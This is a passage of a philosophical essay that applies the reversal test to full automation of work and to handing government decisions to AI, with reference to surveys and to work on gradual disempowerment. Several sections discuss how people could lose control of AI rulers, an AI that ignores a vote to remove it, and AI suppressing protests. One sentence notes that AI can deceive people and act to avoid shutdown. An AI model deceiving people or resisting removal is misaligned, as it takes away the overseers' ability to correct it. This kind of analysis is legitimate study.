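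In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85–89% of lottery winners kept working, which seems to contradict these results. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones. But winners who keep working have both the prize and the salary, whereas Jacobs's respondents had to choose between them. Winners also often cut their hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave. Both results fit people who would prefer not to need a job but don't much mind having one.

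People who leave their jobs may also go on to do other work. Jacobs asked what people would do if they lost their jobs and had a basic income, and let them choose several activities. Among workers who valued their jobs mainly for the pay, 79% chose leisure or travel, but 39% would also look for other paid work or start a business. Among those who valued the work for its own sake, 57% would volunteer or care for others.

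### From sixty hours to forty

Industrial countries have already cut working hours substantially. Full-time workers commonly worked 60 hours a week or more in the late nineteenth century, and they now work around 40. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior opposed shorter hours, arguing that British cotton mills made their whole net profit in the last hour of the day and would lose it if the day were an hour shorter. Ten years later Parliament limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day, and the industry kept growing.

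Workers campaigned for shorter hours while they still had the 60-hour week, and hardly anyone now wants it back. The present preference alone is weak evidence that the cuts were good, since people would probably have grown attached to the 40-hour week anyway. But attachment to the status quo can't explain why workers wanted shorter hours before they had them. The cuts were therefore probably real improvements, and anyone who thinks the improvements stopped at exactly 40 hours should explain why.

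We can learn much less from this history about cutting work to zero. The man whose ideal is 25 hours a week would have welcomed every cut from 60 to 40, and so would someone whose ideal is 10 hours or none, so the lack of regret is equally consistent with all three ideals.

The earlier cuts happened because workers became more productive, earned higher wages and could afford more free time. In many rich countries the share of adults in paid work rose too, as more women took jobs. Full automation would instead shorten the week because employers no longer wanted to pay for the hours.

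### Surveys of attitudes to automation

In a 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School distinguished two kinds of resistance to AI at work. Some people object that AI does a job badly, and others that it shouldn't do the job at all. Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). Each participant rated ten occupations (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026, *Morally Repugnant AI?*). Participants first said whether AI should take over the core tasks of each job "given current capabilities". They then answered again while imagining AI that did those tasks better than humans and at a much lower cost.

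A majority supported automation in 30% of occupations under current AI capabilities and in 58% under improved capabilities, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. People who changed their minds between the two questions had worried that AI would do the work poorly, rather than defending the present as such. They dropped the objection when Friis and Riley asked them to assume that AI would do the work well.

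Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, using seven statements such as "this job should remain off-limits to machines". About 12% of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off-limits however good the AI was. The reversal test doesn't challenge people who think it is simply wrong for a machine to comfort a grieving widow, unless they accept the software therapists already use but reject any more of it.

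In about 30% of occupations, most people opposed automation even by superior machines but didn't find it clearly repugnant. This figure excludes the off-limits occupations, which presumably didn't win majority support either. People may have been thinking of the workers who would lose their jobs, or they may have preferred things as they are. The reversal test would be most informative for these occupations, but it requires asking about less automation than we have now, and Friis and Riley asked only about more.

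Even the 58% doesn't show support for a world without jobs, because participants judged one occupation at a time. A participant might be happy for machines to replace cashiers, expecting the cashiers to find other work, and feel the same about conveyor operators. She could still oppose replacing everyone at once, since then there would be no other work.

Many workers want machines to do part of their job. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) reports that American workers, after considering the risk of losing their jobs or enjoying them less, favoured giving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) 46.1% of the tasks they were asked about. Among workers who resisted, 45% distrusted the AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% feared for their jobs, and 16.3% thought it lacked human qualities. Downes and colleagues found similar distinctions among the academics they questioned,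 one of whom would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture. People like this resemble the man who wants 25 hours, because they want more automation than they have but much less than the maximum.

Other surveys are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues cite an American poll in which 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Someone could agree with that and still want a 20-hour week. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, but found no statistically significant effect of the technology on layoffs or job postings in the most exposed occupations. Fear of losing their jobs may affect what workers tell pollsters about automation.

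### The last essential task

If the economic value of labour rose instead of falling, an hour's work would pay more, and nearly everyone who works for a living would welcome that. An opponent of full automation who wants labour to be worth more hasn't rejected change in both directions, so the test gives no reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

Her objection to full automation is also the most serious one. Work now gives people an income, a place in society and some power over employers and governments. All three depend on somebody wanting to buy their labour, so full automation could remove them all at once.

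The groups in Chan and colleagues' review differ from people in a fully automated economy in ways that matter here:

| Group | Paid hours | Need to work | What their labour is worth to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | None | Usually high | Something, but they can't find a buyer |
| Voluntary retirees | None | Usually low | Often a good deal |
| Lottery winners | Slightly fewer than before | Low | As much as before |
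| People after full automation, with a guaranteed income | Few or none | None | Almost nothing |

Lottery winners who tire of leisure can go back to work, and they don't rely on anyone's goodwill for their money. People with a guaranteed income in a fully automated economy would rely on whoever paid it.

Chan and colleagues give two examples of what such dependence can do. Having their own money helps women leave unhappy marriages, without raising the divorce rate among satisfied women. Citizens of the Gulf states long had secure, well-paid government jobs, and public employees there reported high wellbeing. After the oil price fell in the 2010s, governments cut subsidies on necessities, and when people protested, the authorities often responded with more repression. These governments weren't democratic beforehand, so we can't attribute the repression to dependence alone. Still, a government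 funded by oil has less to fear from a strike than one funded by taxes on wages.

Workers might lose their power suddenly, near the end of automation. Suppose an economy needs ten kinds of task and stops if any one of them stops. Machines already do six of them, and each further task handed to machines adds a benefit of 1. Workers' ability to stop production is worth 5 to them as long as they still do at least one task. Going from six to nine is worth +3. Going all the way to ten is worth 4 − 5 = −1, and going back to five is also worth −1.

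Someone who believed these numbers would reject both full automation and slightly less automation than today. If we asked her only about those two changes, she would look biased towards the status quo, but she would welcome machines doing a seventh, eighth or ninth task. If she also objected to automating the seventh task, this argument wouldn't explain why, and we could reasonably ask her for another reason.

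The real decline would probably be less abrupt. A company that needed only a handful of workers could pay them well enough to prevent a strike, so most people would lose their power before the last task was automated. Nobody knows which task will be the last, which is a reason to be careful before reaching it. Stopping at nine tasks would require laws, because a single company would gain the benefit of automating the tenth while everyone shared the loss of power, and so would have little reason to stop on its own.

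Voting rights or ownership of the machines might replace the power that people now get from work. If they did, the objection that ending human labour would leave people powerless would be much weaker. Someone who makes this objection should therefore be willing to reconsider if she became convinced that people wouldn't be powerless.

### Purpose without necessity

Suppose the law gave everyone a comfortable share of what the machines produced, and people had enough political power to secure it. Displaced workers would then keep their living standards, and some of the worry about status might disappear too. Chan and colleagues describe a German study in which unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their incomes and daily routines hardly changed. A British study found that unemployment does less psychological harm to people whose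 partners or neighbours are also unemployed. Much of the stigma seems to come from being without a job when others expect you to have one, and nobody would expect that in a world without jobs.

The effects on the mind may be harder to remedy. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that early retirement causes cognitive decline. Hobbies and volunteering seem to partly protect older people, and some studies find benefits from as little as an hour or two of volunteering a week. People might therefore need something to replace work, but it wouldn't have to fill 40 hours a week.

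The worry about purpose extends beyond jobs. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody's effort is necessary for any practical purpose. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as only "shallow redundancy", which Bostrom would address with a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games and conversation. Under "deep redundancy", even activities we pursue for our own improvement would become unnecessary. For example, tiny machines could exercise our bodies while we slept, and AI could put knowledge into our brains without study.

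Bostrom is still optimistic, mainly because life could be full of beauty and pleasure, and AI could set us challenges that made full use of our abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose". He also questions whether a meaningful life requires us to produce anything good. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks it does, in which case deep utopia would lack something essential. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and people in deep utopia would have more opportunity for that than we do.

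Hammerton finds the discussion effective but unfinished. Bostrom says that wonderful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, so we can't tell whether they would. He also doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. A reader who agrees with Metz therefore has no strong reason to change her mind, and her objection would still apply even if everyone's income and power were secure.

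People might also lose some of their sense of purpose long before they reach deep utopia. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which publicly showing that a machine can do a job makes the job less meaningful to the people who still do it. If wages adjust fully, employers have to pay more to compensate, so pay can rise while the work becomes less meaningful. Someone who objects to even a small increase in automation could cite this effect. But it may not be universal. Computers have been better than people at chess for decades, and people still devote their lives to it, although chess was never a job that needed doing.

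We can also apply the reversal test to necessity. If it is good for us that things depend on our efforts, would it be better if more things did? Without washing machines and vaccines, the people who do laundry and nurse the sick would be more necessary than they are now, but hardly anyone would want that. The woman could reply that a good life needs some useful effort, though less than most people now have to make. That is plausible, but then she should welcome a good deal more automation and object only when almost nothing depended on her. To know whether she would be right even then, we would need to compare the value of being useful with the value of everything she would get in exchange, a comparison Hammerton found missing from Bostrom's book.

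## Applying the test to handing decisions to AI

The woman also thinks it would be bad if AI ran the government and bad if someone removed every automated decision from public life. A suitable parameter here is the share of important collective decisions that AI systems take without human approval. "Important" leaves out traffic lights, "collective" leaves out the film a program recommends to one viewer, and "without human approval" leaves out advice that an official is free to ignore. The share could rise in stages:

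| Arrangement | Who has the last word |
|---|---|
| Software forecasts tax revenue or flags suspicious benefit claims, and officials decide what to do | Officials, case by case |
| AI decides benefit claims or tax assessments | Officials or courts, if someone appeals |
| AI sets interest rates or hospital budgets within legal limits | Parliament, by changing the limits |
| AI writes laws that take effect unless parliament objects | Parliament, if it objects in time |
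| AI takes nearly all important decisions, but voters can dismiss it | Voters, at intervals |
| AI takes nearly all important decisions, and nobody can dismiss it | The AI |

Governments today are mostly at the first stage, with some routine decisions at the second. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest tracking a similar quantity in business, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. They think people have so far delegated only a few economic choices to algorithms, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics.

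The share of decisions made by AI doesn't show whether people can remove the AI. An AI government that voters can dismiss is much less frightening than one they can't, even if both make the same number of decisions. The share also doesn't show whether human approval has become a formality. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes a chief executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice. He asks when the executive's role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead", though officially the AI would still be making no decisions.

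### Would less delegation be better?

The reversal question is whether it would be better if AI made fewer important collective decisions than it does today. Anyone who says yes passes the test, because they don't reject change in both directions. For example, a campaigner who wants officials to decide every benefit claim can oppose AI stewardship and still pass.

The woman's two answers were about extremes, so it's fairer to ask her about moderate changes, such as returning some benefit decisions to officials and letting AI set hospital budgets. If she thinks both would be bad, she should explain why. One possible reason is that an appeal can correct a wrongly refused benefit, but hardly anyone can appeal against a badly divided budget.

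Bostrom and Ord speculate that status quo bias may be weaker in opinions about economic policy than about human nature, because people have more practice thinking about economic changes. If they're right, we should expect more bias in opinions about handing decisions to AI than in opinions about tax rates, because nobody has lived under AI stewardship.

### When the present level is near zero

Bostrom and Ord's argument relies on local optima being rare. They don't discuss the end of a range, which is often the best available point. For example, the best amount of lead in drinking water is zero, and it isn't biased to say so.

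Suppose the ideal level of delegation is equally likely to be any whole number from −5 to 10, but only levels from 0 to 10 are possible. A negative ideal means people would go below zero if they could. If things get worse with distance from the ideal, zero is the best available level whenever the ideal is zero or lower, which is 6 of the 16 cases. A middle level such as 3 is best in only 1 of the 16.

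This makes defending a present level of 0 much weaker evidence of bias. Under the same assumptions as before, half of people are biased, 90% of biased people defend the present level, and unbiased people defend it only when it is best. A person who defends a present level of 3 then has a 94% chance of being biased, compared with 71% for a person who defends a present level of 0.

However, the present level of delegation is slightly above zero. If we call it 1, more delegation would be an improvement in 9 of 16 cases, less would be an improvement in 6, and the present level would be best in only one. The argument therefore supports abolishing the automated decisions we already have more than it supports keeping them, as the woman wants to do.

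The result also depends on how far below zero the ideal could be. If it could be no lower than −1, zero would be best in 2 of 12 cases (17%). If it could be as low as −10, zero would be best in 11 of 21 cases (52%). So anyone who uses this argument needs a reason to think even a little delegation does harm.

We can avoid the end of the range by choosing a broader parameter, the number of collective decisions that voters leave to officials they can't vote out directly. Voters already leave many to judges and central bankers. Would it be better if they left fewer? Someone who thinks central bankers already have too much power can consistently oppose giving the same power to AI. Someone who is content with independent central bankers but wouldn't accept an AI in their place needs to identify a difference. She might say that a parliament can question a central banker and understand the answers,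 or that a central banker has to live in the economy he manages. Both answers are reasonable, but they concern who decides rather than how much people delegate.

### A society that AI already governs

We can also apply the test in the other direction, starting with AI in charge. Imagine a society that AI has governed well for a hundred years. Crime is low, public services work, and the AI would obey a vote to end its rule. Should the people vote to restore human rule?

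If the woman says yes, she prefers human rule in both societies, so her preference doesn't follow the status quo. She might still be mistaken, but status quo bias wouldn't explain the mistake.

If she says no, she favours whichever government each society already has, as a biased person would. But she might have good reasons for treating the two societies differently. The people in the story know that their AI governs well, because they have lived under it for a century, while we would be relying on predictions. They may also have lost the skills to govern themselves, so going back could be very harmful.

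To remove these differences, suppose we had as much evidence about the AI as they do, and they had kept their political skills by running their own towns. If the woman would still keep human rule here and AI rule there, she needs another reason. Cohen's principle might supply one if each society's way of governing itself had become valuable. Otherwise, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

If the people in such a society voted on whether to keep the AI, we would learn less from a vote to keep it than from a vote against it, because most people grow attached to the lives they have. The AI might also have shaped their opinions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour. Even those who voted to restore human rule would never have met a human politician, and might idealise them.

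The story also assumes that the AI would obey the vote. If it ignored the result, people couldn't correct a mistake by voting. Someone could therefore consistently accept AI rule that voters can end and refuse AI rule that they can't.

### What surveys have asked

Pollsters have mostly asked whether anyone should build very capable AI, rather than whether life would be good if such AI governed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Participants read that "superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. One example was coordinating complex global systems better than human-led institutions. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

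The main result of the Future of Life Institute's survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), is that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until scientists could show that it was safe and controllable. The institute also organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific agreement that it is safe.

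Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the two groups separately. Thirty per cent said nobody should ever develop superintelligence, and 34% said developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe.

The 34% object to an attempt to build superhuman AI under present safety conditions, but they may not object to having it. The 30% might object to having it, but some of them probably do so only because they think no attempt could ever be safe. The survey therefore shows that at most about three in ten Americans reject having superhuman AI in itself, unless some who asked for proof of safety would still have objected after getting it.

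On a question closer to AI stewardship, participants rated possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% thought that replacing human decision-making was a good one. The share was 75% among people who knew most about what AI can already do, and 49% among those who knew least. That difference is less meaningful than it looks, because the knowledge test partly measured whether people knew that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, which would worry almost anyone.

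Someone can also think a reason is good without thinking it outweighs the others. In the same survey, 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 57% thought that creating new institutions for cooperation was a good reason to develop less powerful, expert-level AI.

The Sentience Institute's AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) survey asks Americans about bans on AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports from the survey's 2021 and 2023 data that 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, in a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults, 66% of those with an opinion supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. Among 1,510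 adults recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, the figure was 57%. People could support a ban because they fear the attempt to build such AI or because they dislike the result, and an AI could be sentient, meaning it has feelings, without governing anyone.

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked Americans about government more directly in a 2025 survey. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 60% opposed AI having a role in decisions about how to govern the country. But Pew also found that 70% thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61% in identifying criminal suspects.

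These questions concern the role AI should have, so they are closer to a question about a destination. But Pew didn't ask people to assume that the AI was safe, and many were presumably judging the AI they knew. Officials already use AI, so if the 60% meant that it should have no role in government at all, some of them want less than there is now and would pass the reversal test. The same is true of people who want more control over AI in their own lives. They made up 61% of Pew's sample, according to The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*, and 57% believed that they had little or no control.

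*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer Pew survey that let people object in either direction, although it was about pace. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. About two-thirds said too quickly, 2% said too slowly, and about one in five said the pace was about right. A similar number weren't sure. So at most about a fifth could be rejecting both a faster and a slower pace. The rest may have other biases, but they aren't defending the present pace.

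### Mistakes that people can't correct

The main case for asymmetric caution about AI stewardship is that handing over power can remove the means of getting it back. Voters can replace a parliament that passes a bad tax law, but they may have nobody to vote out if parliament has handed the power to tax to AI.

Suppose AI government has a 90% chance of making life better by 1 unit a year for a century, and a 10% chance of making it worse by 10 units a year. If people could end a bad AI government after four years, handing over power would have an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = +86. If they couldn't end it within the century, the expected value would be 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. The AI is equally likely to govern well in both cases, but handing over power is worthwhile only if people can take it back. (If people would also learn more about the AI by waiting, option value gives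 them a further reason to delay.)

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose this ability without any AI system seizing power. They argue that governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because governments depend on them. A state needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its policies, and soldiers and police to enforce them. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, and even a dictator has to take some account of that.

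If AI did all of this work, the state would have less reason to respond to citizens, and citizens would have fewer ways to put pressure on it. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to understand the law and work out how to change it. AI systems could also detect a protest movement and stop it before it had any effect.

These losses could make one another worse. If a government supported people who had lost their wages to AI, it would gain power over their incomes just when it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

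Competition could push people to delegate decisions to AI even if they didn't want to. In Aguirre's example, a military commander faces an enemy whose AI makes faster decisions, so he doesn't have time to check everything his own AI does. Each step might be sensible for the person who takes it. Aguirre thinks people would eventually be no more able to turn off these systems than to turn off oil companies or the internet.

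*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument about incentives and does not estimate how likely this outcome is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If an economic crash or a disaster far worse than the 2026 attacks interrupted that progress, governments would still need people for many tasks, and people might have time to protect their position. But an interruption that came late enough would help little.

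Irreversibility is a reason to be careful about particular kinds of delegation. People can stop using AI to decide benefit claims whenever they like if appeals still work and enough officials know how to do the job, but they may not be able to stop using an AI that commands the police. Someone who is mainly worried about permanent mistakes should therefore care less about the share of decisions AI makes than about whether people could take back control of them, and has no reason to insist on today's share.

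### What Aguirre leaves open

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should prevent companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants companies to build powerful tools that stay under human control instead, including tools to improve democratic decision-making. He therefore favors having much more AI of this kind in public life than there is now.

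He also says that humanity might eventually choose AI stewardship and build systems more like "wise and powerful benefactors", once people understood them well enough and had the institutions to do it safely. He thinks all of humanity should make such a "momentous and irreversible" decision deliberately. Like the 34% in Bryson Gillette's survey, he objects to trying this under present conditions.

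This is hard to reconcile with his claim that people could never control superintelligence. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligent system to a fern in charge of General Motors. He also cites Ashby's law, roughly the principle that a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary. If he is right, people could learn enough from research to decide whether to trust their benefactors, but never enough to supervise them.

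Ashby's law may prove less than Aguirre thinks, because people don't always need detailed control. Voters understand very little of what their government does each day, but they can still remove it if they dislike the results. That one power can be enough, but only if it works, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear that it wouldn't.

### Human rule is dangerous too

The obvious reply to these arguments is that human rule isn't safe. Human governments have started world wars, let their own citizens starve and committed genocide, and several could start a nuclear war at short notice. If human rule had a 12% chance of ending in permanent disaster this century and AI stewardship had an 8% chance, a person who cared most about avoiding it should support the handover.

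Kulveit and colleagues accept that human institutions have produced abhorrent results. But they argue that even the worst institutions relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and that institutions eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This has been an advantage of human rule so far, but it depends on rulers needing people, and a dictator with AI soldiers and police might not.

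Such a dictator could personally approve every important decision, so the share of decisions AI makes without human approval would be zero. Refusing AI stewardship therefore doesn't prevent permanent tyranny, and someone who opposes stewardship because it might be permanent should be just as worried about human rulers with AI armies.

Many people already distrust the humans who would be in charge. In the 2026 Pew survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, that share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Some of this distrust evidently depends on who holds office, which an election can change.

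Nobody has good estimates of the risks of human rule or of AI stewardship. Human rule has a long and often terrible record, while AI has no record of governing, so we know much less about how it would go wrong. The reply shows that we can't assume keeping humans in charge is the safe choice, but anyone who wants to hand over power still has to show that AI would be safer.

### Self-government apart from its results

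Some people would object to AI stewardship even if the AI were perfectly safe and governed better than humans do, because they think people should govern themselves. Aguirre concedes that a world of powerful AI systems outside human control might be a good one for humans to live in, but says "it wouldn't be our world".

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet they have little influence in the states where they live. Humanity as a whole could similarly lose the ability to direct the economy towards ends of its own choosing, even if nobody's quality of life fell. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss.

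If self-government is one good thing among others, the reversal test still applies. To apply it, we ask whether it would be better if people governed themselves more than they do now, for example through more referendums or citizens' assemblies. Someone who thinks it would be better passes the test. Someone who thinks that both more and less self-government would be bad needs to give a reason, such as that voting on everything would take too much time.

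The reversal test applies to objections about consequences, so it doesn't apply to the objection that people have a right to govern themselves. Bostrom and Ord also mention, but mostly set aside, the idea that a state of affairs is worth less if it came about through a wrong. On that view, an AI government that people freely chose could be better than one a company imposed, even if daily life under both were identical.

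Consent might not be enough to justify a permanent handover. Most people think nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, and a generation that gave up power for good would also be giving up the power of people not yet born. Someone who objects on these grounds could accept AI government if every generation had a real chance to end it, but would reject a permanent one even if everyone alive had voted for it.

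She would also have to decide how much weight to give the right. If AI government would prevent a thousand deaths a year in a large country, she might reasonably say that people may still prefer to govern themselves. She would have to value the right very highly to say the same if it would prevent a million.

History provides some evidence that people value self-government for more than its familiarity. Most people in the European colonies didn't govern themselves, yet many demanded the right to, often at great personal risk. Like the workers who campaigned for shorter hours, they wanted something they didn't have, so attachment to the status quo can't explain their demand. But colonial governments usually exploited the people they ruled, and many who wanted independence may mainly have wanted to be rid of bad government. Their struggles are therefore weaker evidence about whether people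 would reject a ruler who governed them well.

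## Bias towards the new, and how to put the test to survey respondents

The woman's brother expects cognitive enhancement to go well. Suppose he is just as keen on machines taking over all human work and on AI running the government. She could fairly ask whether he likes these changes because they are new. Bostrom and Ord foresaw this question and wrote that opponents of enhancement could "return fire" by accusing its supporters of a bias towards the new. They offered the reversal test as a way to decide between the two sides' intuitions, but it applies only to the people who object.

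### Progress bias

Hofmann (2019), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, uses "progress bias" as a general term for whatever drives unwarranted optimism about science and technology. Using human enhancement as his example, he argues that ethicists have exaggerated how much status quo bias holds back new technology. He thinks the forces behind this bias are weaker than they suppose, that it is at best one of many influences on attitudes, and that it may not be a major cause of irrational decisions. He suggests that forces favoring new technology may be just as strong, and he proposes a test to reduce them.

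In a later overview of biases in bioethics, Hofmann defines progress bias more narrowly, as arguing for particular solutions because they symbolise novelty and progress. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias in almost the same way, as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

Other writers describe related mistakes. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (Caviola, Mannino and colleagues, 2014) lists undue optimism alongside status quo bias. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* describes a "horizon bias", the belief that anything we can imagine doing with technology is nearly within reach. If the brother thinks AI will cure ageing by 2030, he may be wrong about the date and still right that a cure would be good. Only a liking for new things because they are new would distort his judgment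 of how good a post-AGI world would be to live in.

Football provides some evidence of a preference for intervening. In 2007 the sports psychologist Michael Bar-Eli and his colleagues published an analysis of 286 penalty kicks. The goalkeepers dived left or right about 94% of the time, although they saved a larger share of kicks when they stayed in the middle. A goalkeeper who stands still and lets in a goal looks as if he didn't try, and a minister who declines to buy an AI system that other countries are buying may worry about looking the same. But the goalkeepers stayed in the middle so rarely that the comparison depends on very few kicks, and the study doesn't show a preference for the new, because diving is what goalkeepers usually do.

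Researchers could measure a liking for novelty more directly by borrowing the method of the status quo experiments. They would give every respondent the same description of an AI system and its results, but tell half that engineers had just invented it and the other half that hospitals had used it for thirty years. If more people wanted the system when they thought it was new, novelty itself would be attracting them.

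### A question for enthusiasts

The brother could have formed his opinion only by liking whatever is new, and he would still pass the reversal test, because he wants more intelligence and doesn't want less. His answer isn't surprising either. In the earlier example with eleven levels of intelligence, the present level is best in only one case out of eleven, but one step up would be an improvement in five.

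Approving of both raising and lowering a parameter would be as odd as rejecting both. It implies that the present level is worse than the levels on either side, and such low points are as rare as high points. For example, a new manager who would be equally happy to merge her departments or split them up, so long as something changed, would need to explain why the present arrangement is worse than either alternative. But most enthusiasts favour one direction, so we need to ask them a different question: at what level would you stop, and why there?

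Suppose AI now makes 10% of a city's budget decisions and the brother would like it to make 20%. We can ask what he would want if it already made 20%. If he says 30%, and then says 40% for a city already at 30%, he seems to want the increase rather than any particular level. If he says 20% every time, he wants that level, and we can discuss whether it is a good one.

A moving ideal can be reasonable. Perhaps the city would learn from each step how well AI divides money, so that 30% would be sensible only after 20% had worked. Then he should be able to say which results would persuade him to stop or turn back. Some enthusiasts will say they would never stop, and that can be reasonable too. The best number of smallpox cases is zero, so continuing to vaccinate until there were none wasn't progress bias.

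He can also judge that the next step would be an improvement without knowing which level is best. Failing to name a stopping point is therefore weaker evidence of bias than an unexplained double rejection. That failure matters more if he wants to make the whole change at once, or if the step can't be reversed, because then he is relying on a belief about which level is best.

### Using the test as a weapon

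Bostrom and Ord quoted Kean Birch among the opponents of genetic selection. Two years later, Birch's *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (2008) described their test as a means "to overcome opposition to human enhancement". The test can be used unfairly for that purpose.

One way to misuse the reversal test is to choose the parameter that most embarrasses an opponent. Suppose a campaigner objects to AI deciding benefit claims because claimants can't argue with it. A supporter says the AI makes decisions more accurate, and asks whether she would like them to be less accurate. She says no, and he concludes that she must think the present error rate is ideal. But her objection was that claimants would lose the chance to argue, and she would gladly give them more of it than they have now. If the AI is more accurate, she does need to explain why the gain isn't worth the loss, but that is an ordinary argument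 about trade-offs and has nothing to do with local optima.

The fairest parameter is usually the one the objection is about. But an objector can cheat by describing her objection in terms of something so narrow that she will always want more of it, such as the share of claims decided by officials who have met the claimant. If the two sides can't agree on a parameter, they can apply the test to each one proposed.

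Another misuse is to treat a shifted burden of proof as a refutation. Bostrom and Ord say that if opponents of enhancement can't pass the test, "the indictment of status quo bias stands", but an indictment is only a charge. In their introduction they also say that removing the bias reveals the objections as "extremely implausible". That claim is about whether the objections are true, not just how people came to hold them, so it needs evidence about enhancement. They offer some, such as that greater intelligence would help cure diseases, and their case for enhancement depends on that evidence rather than on their opponents' failure to answer.

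People also take a failure to explain a judgment as a sign that the judgment is unsound. Janhonen assumes that feeling usually comes before reasoning in forming judgments. If so, we should expect people to have trouble explaining even their sound judgments. For example, most English speakers can hear that "a red big bus" is wrong, but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives.

The woman's unexplained feeling about AI stewardship deserves less trust than her ear for grammar, because English speakers have had years of practice with adjectives and nobody has had any with AI governments. But her silence doesn't reveal her motive, since she may not want to discuss her religion with a stranger, or she may think of her reason later.

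### Sparrow's version of the test

*Imposing Genetic Diversity* (Sparrow, 2015) adapted the reversal test to examine the idea that genetic diversity is valuable. Rosemarie Garland-Thomson had argued that disability is worth conserving because it gives people stories, knowledge and moral lessons that they would otherwise lack. The philosopher Julian Savulescu believes that parents should select the best child they can, but he had also said that a world of clones would be boring.

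Sparrow imagines that the diversity has already gone. In one of his stories, a mysterious geological event in 2050 almost ends the birth of children with conditions such as Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis. Some bioethicists propose restoring the old rate by adding a chemical to the water. The chemical would injure nobody, because it would only change which sperm fertilise which eggs, and therefore which children are born. In another story, every child for a century has been a clone with perfect teeth and an IQ of 160, and rebels plan to smuggle more varied, slightly less fortunate embryos into the clone banks.

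Sparrow grants that someone could accept either plan. But he compares them with a third, in which a government creates a few people whose lives are barely worth living, because their presence makes everyone else kinder and happier. He is inclined to find this repugnant, and he thinks the other two plans also create people with worse lives than others who might have been born in their place, mainly for someone else's benefit. He concludes that if we wouldn't impose diversity, we have little reason to conserve it by restricting genetic selection.

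Sparrow's test differs slightly from the one Bostrom and Ord proposed. They would ask Garland-Thomson whether more genetic diversity would be better than the present amount. Sparrow touches on that only in a footnote, where he supposes that she would be reluctant to say yes. His main question keeps the same two worlds but reverses the direction of change, as De Brigard did with the experience machine. If diversity is now at 5 and genetic selection would reduce it to 2, Bostrom and Ord would ask about a rise from 5 to 8, while Sparrow asks about a rise from 2 to 5. Two of the replies to his article discuss this difference: Campbell and Wahlert's *Is Disability Conservationism Rooted in Status Quo Bias?* (2015) and one by the philosopher Russell Powell.

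Sparrow's question has the advantage that we can identify a preference for whatever is present without knowing how rare local optima are. Someone who prefers 5 when the world is at 5, and 2 when it is at 2, has that preference. But the comparison is fair only if the reversed change is otherwise like the original one. In Sparrow's first story it isn't, because restoring diversity means secretly or openly medicating a whole population, and a person could object to that while thinking the more diverse world was better.

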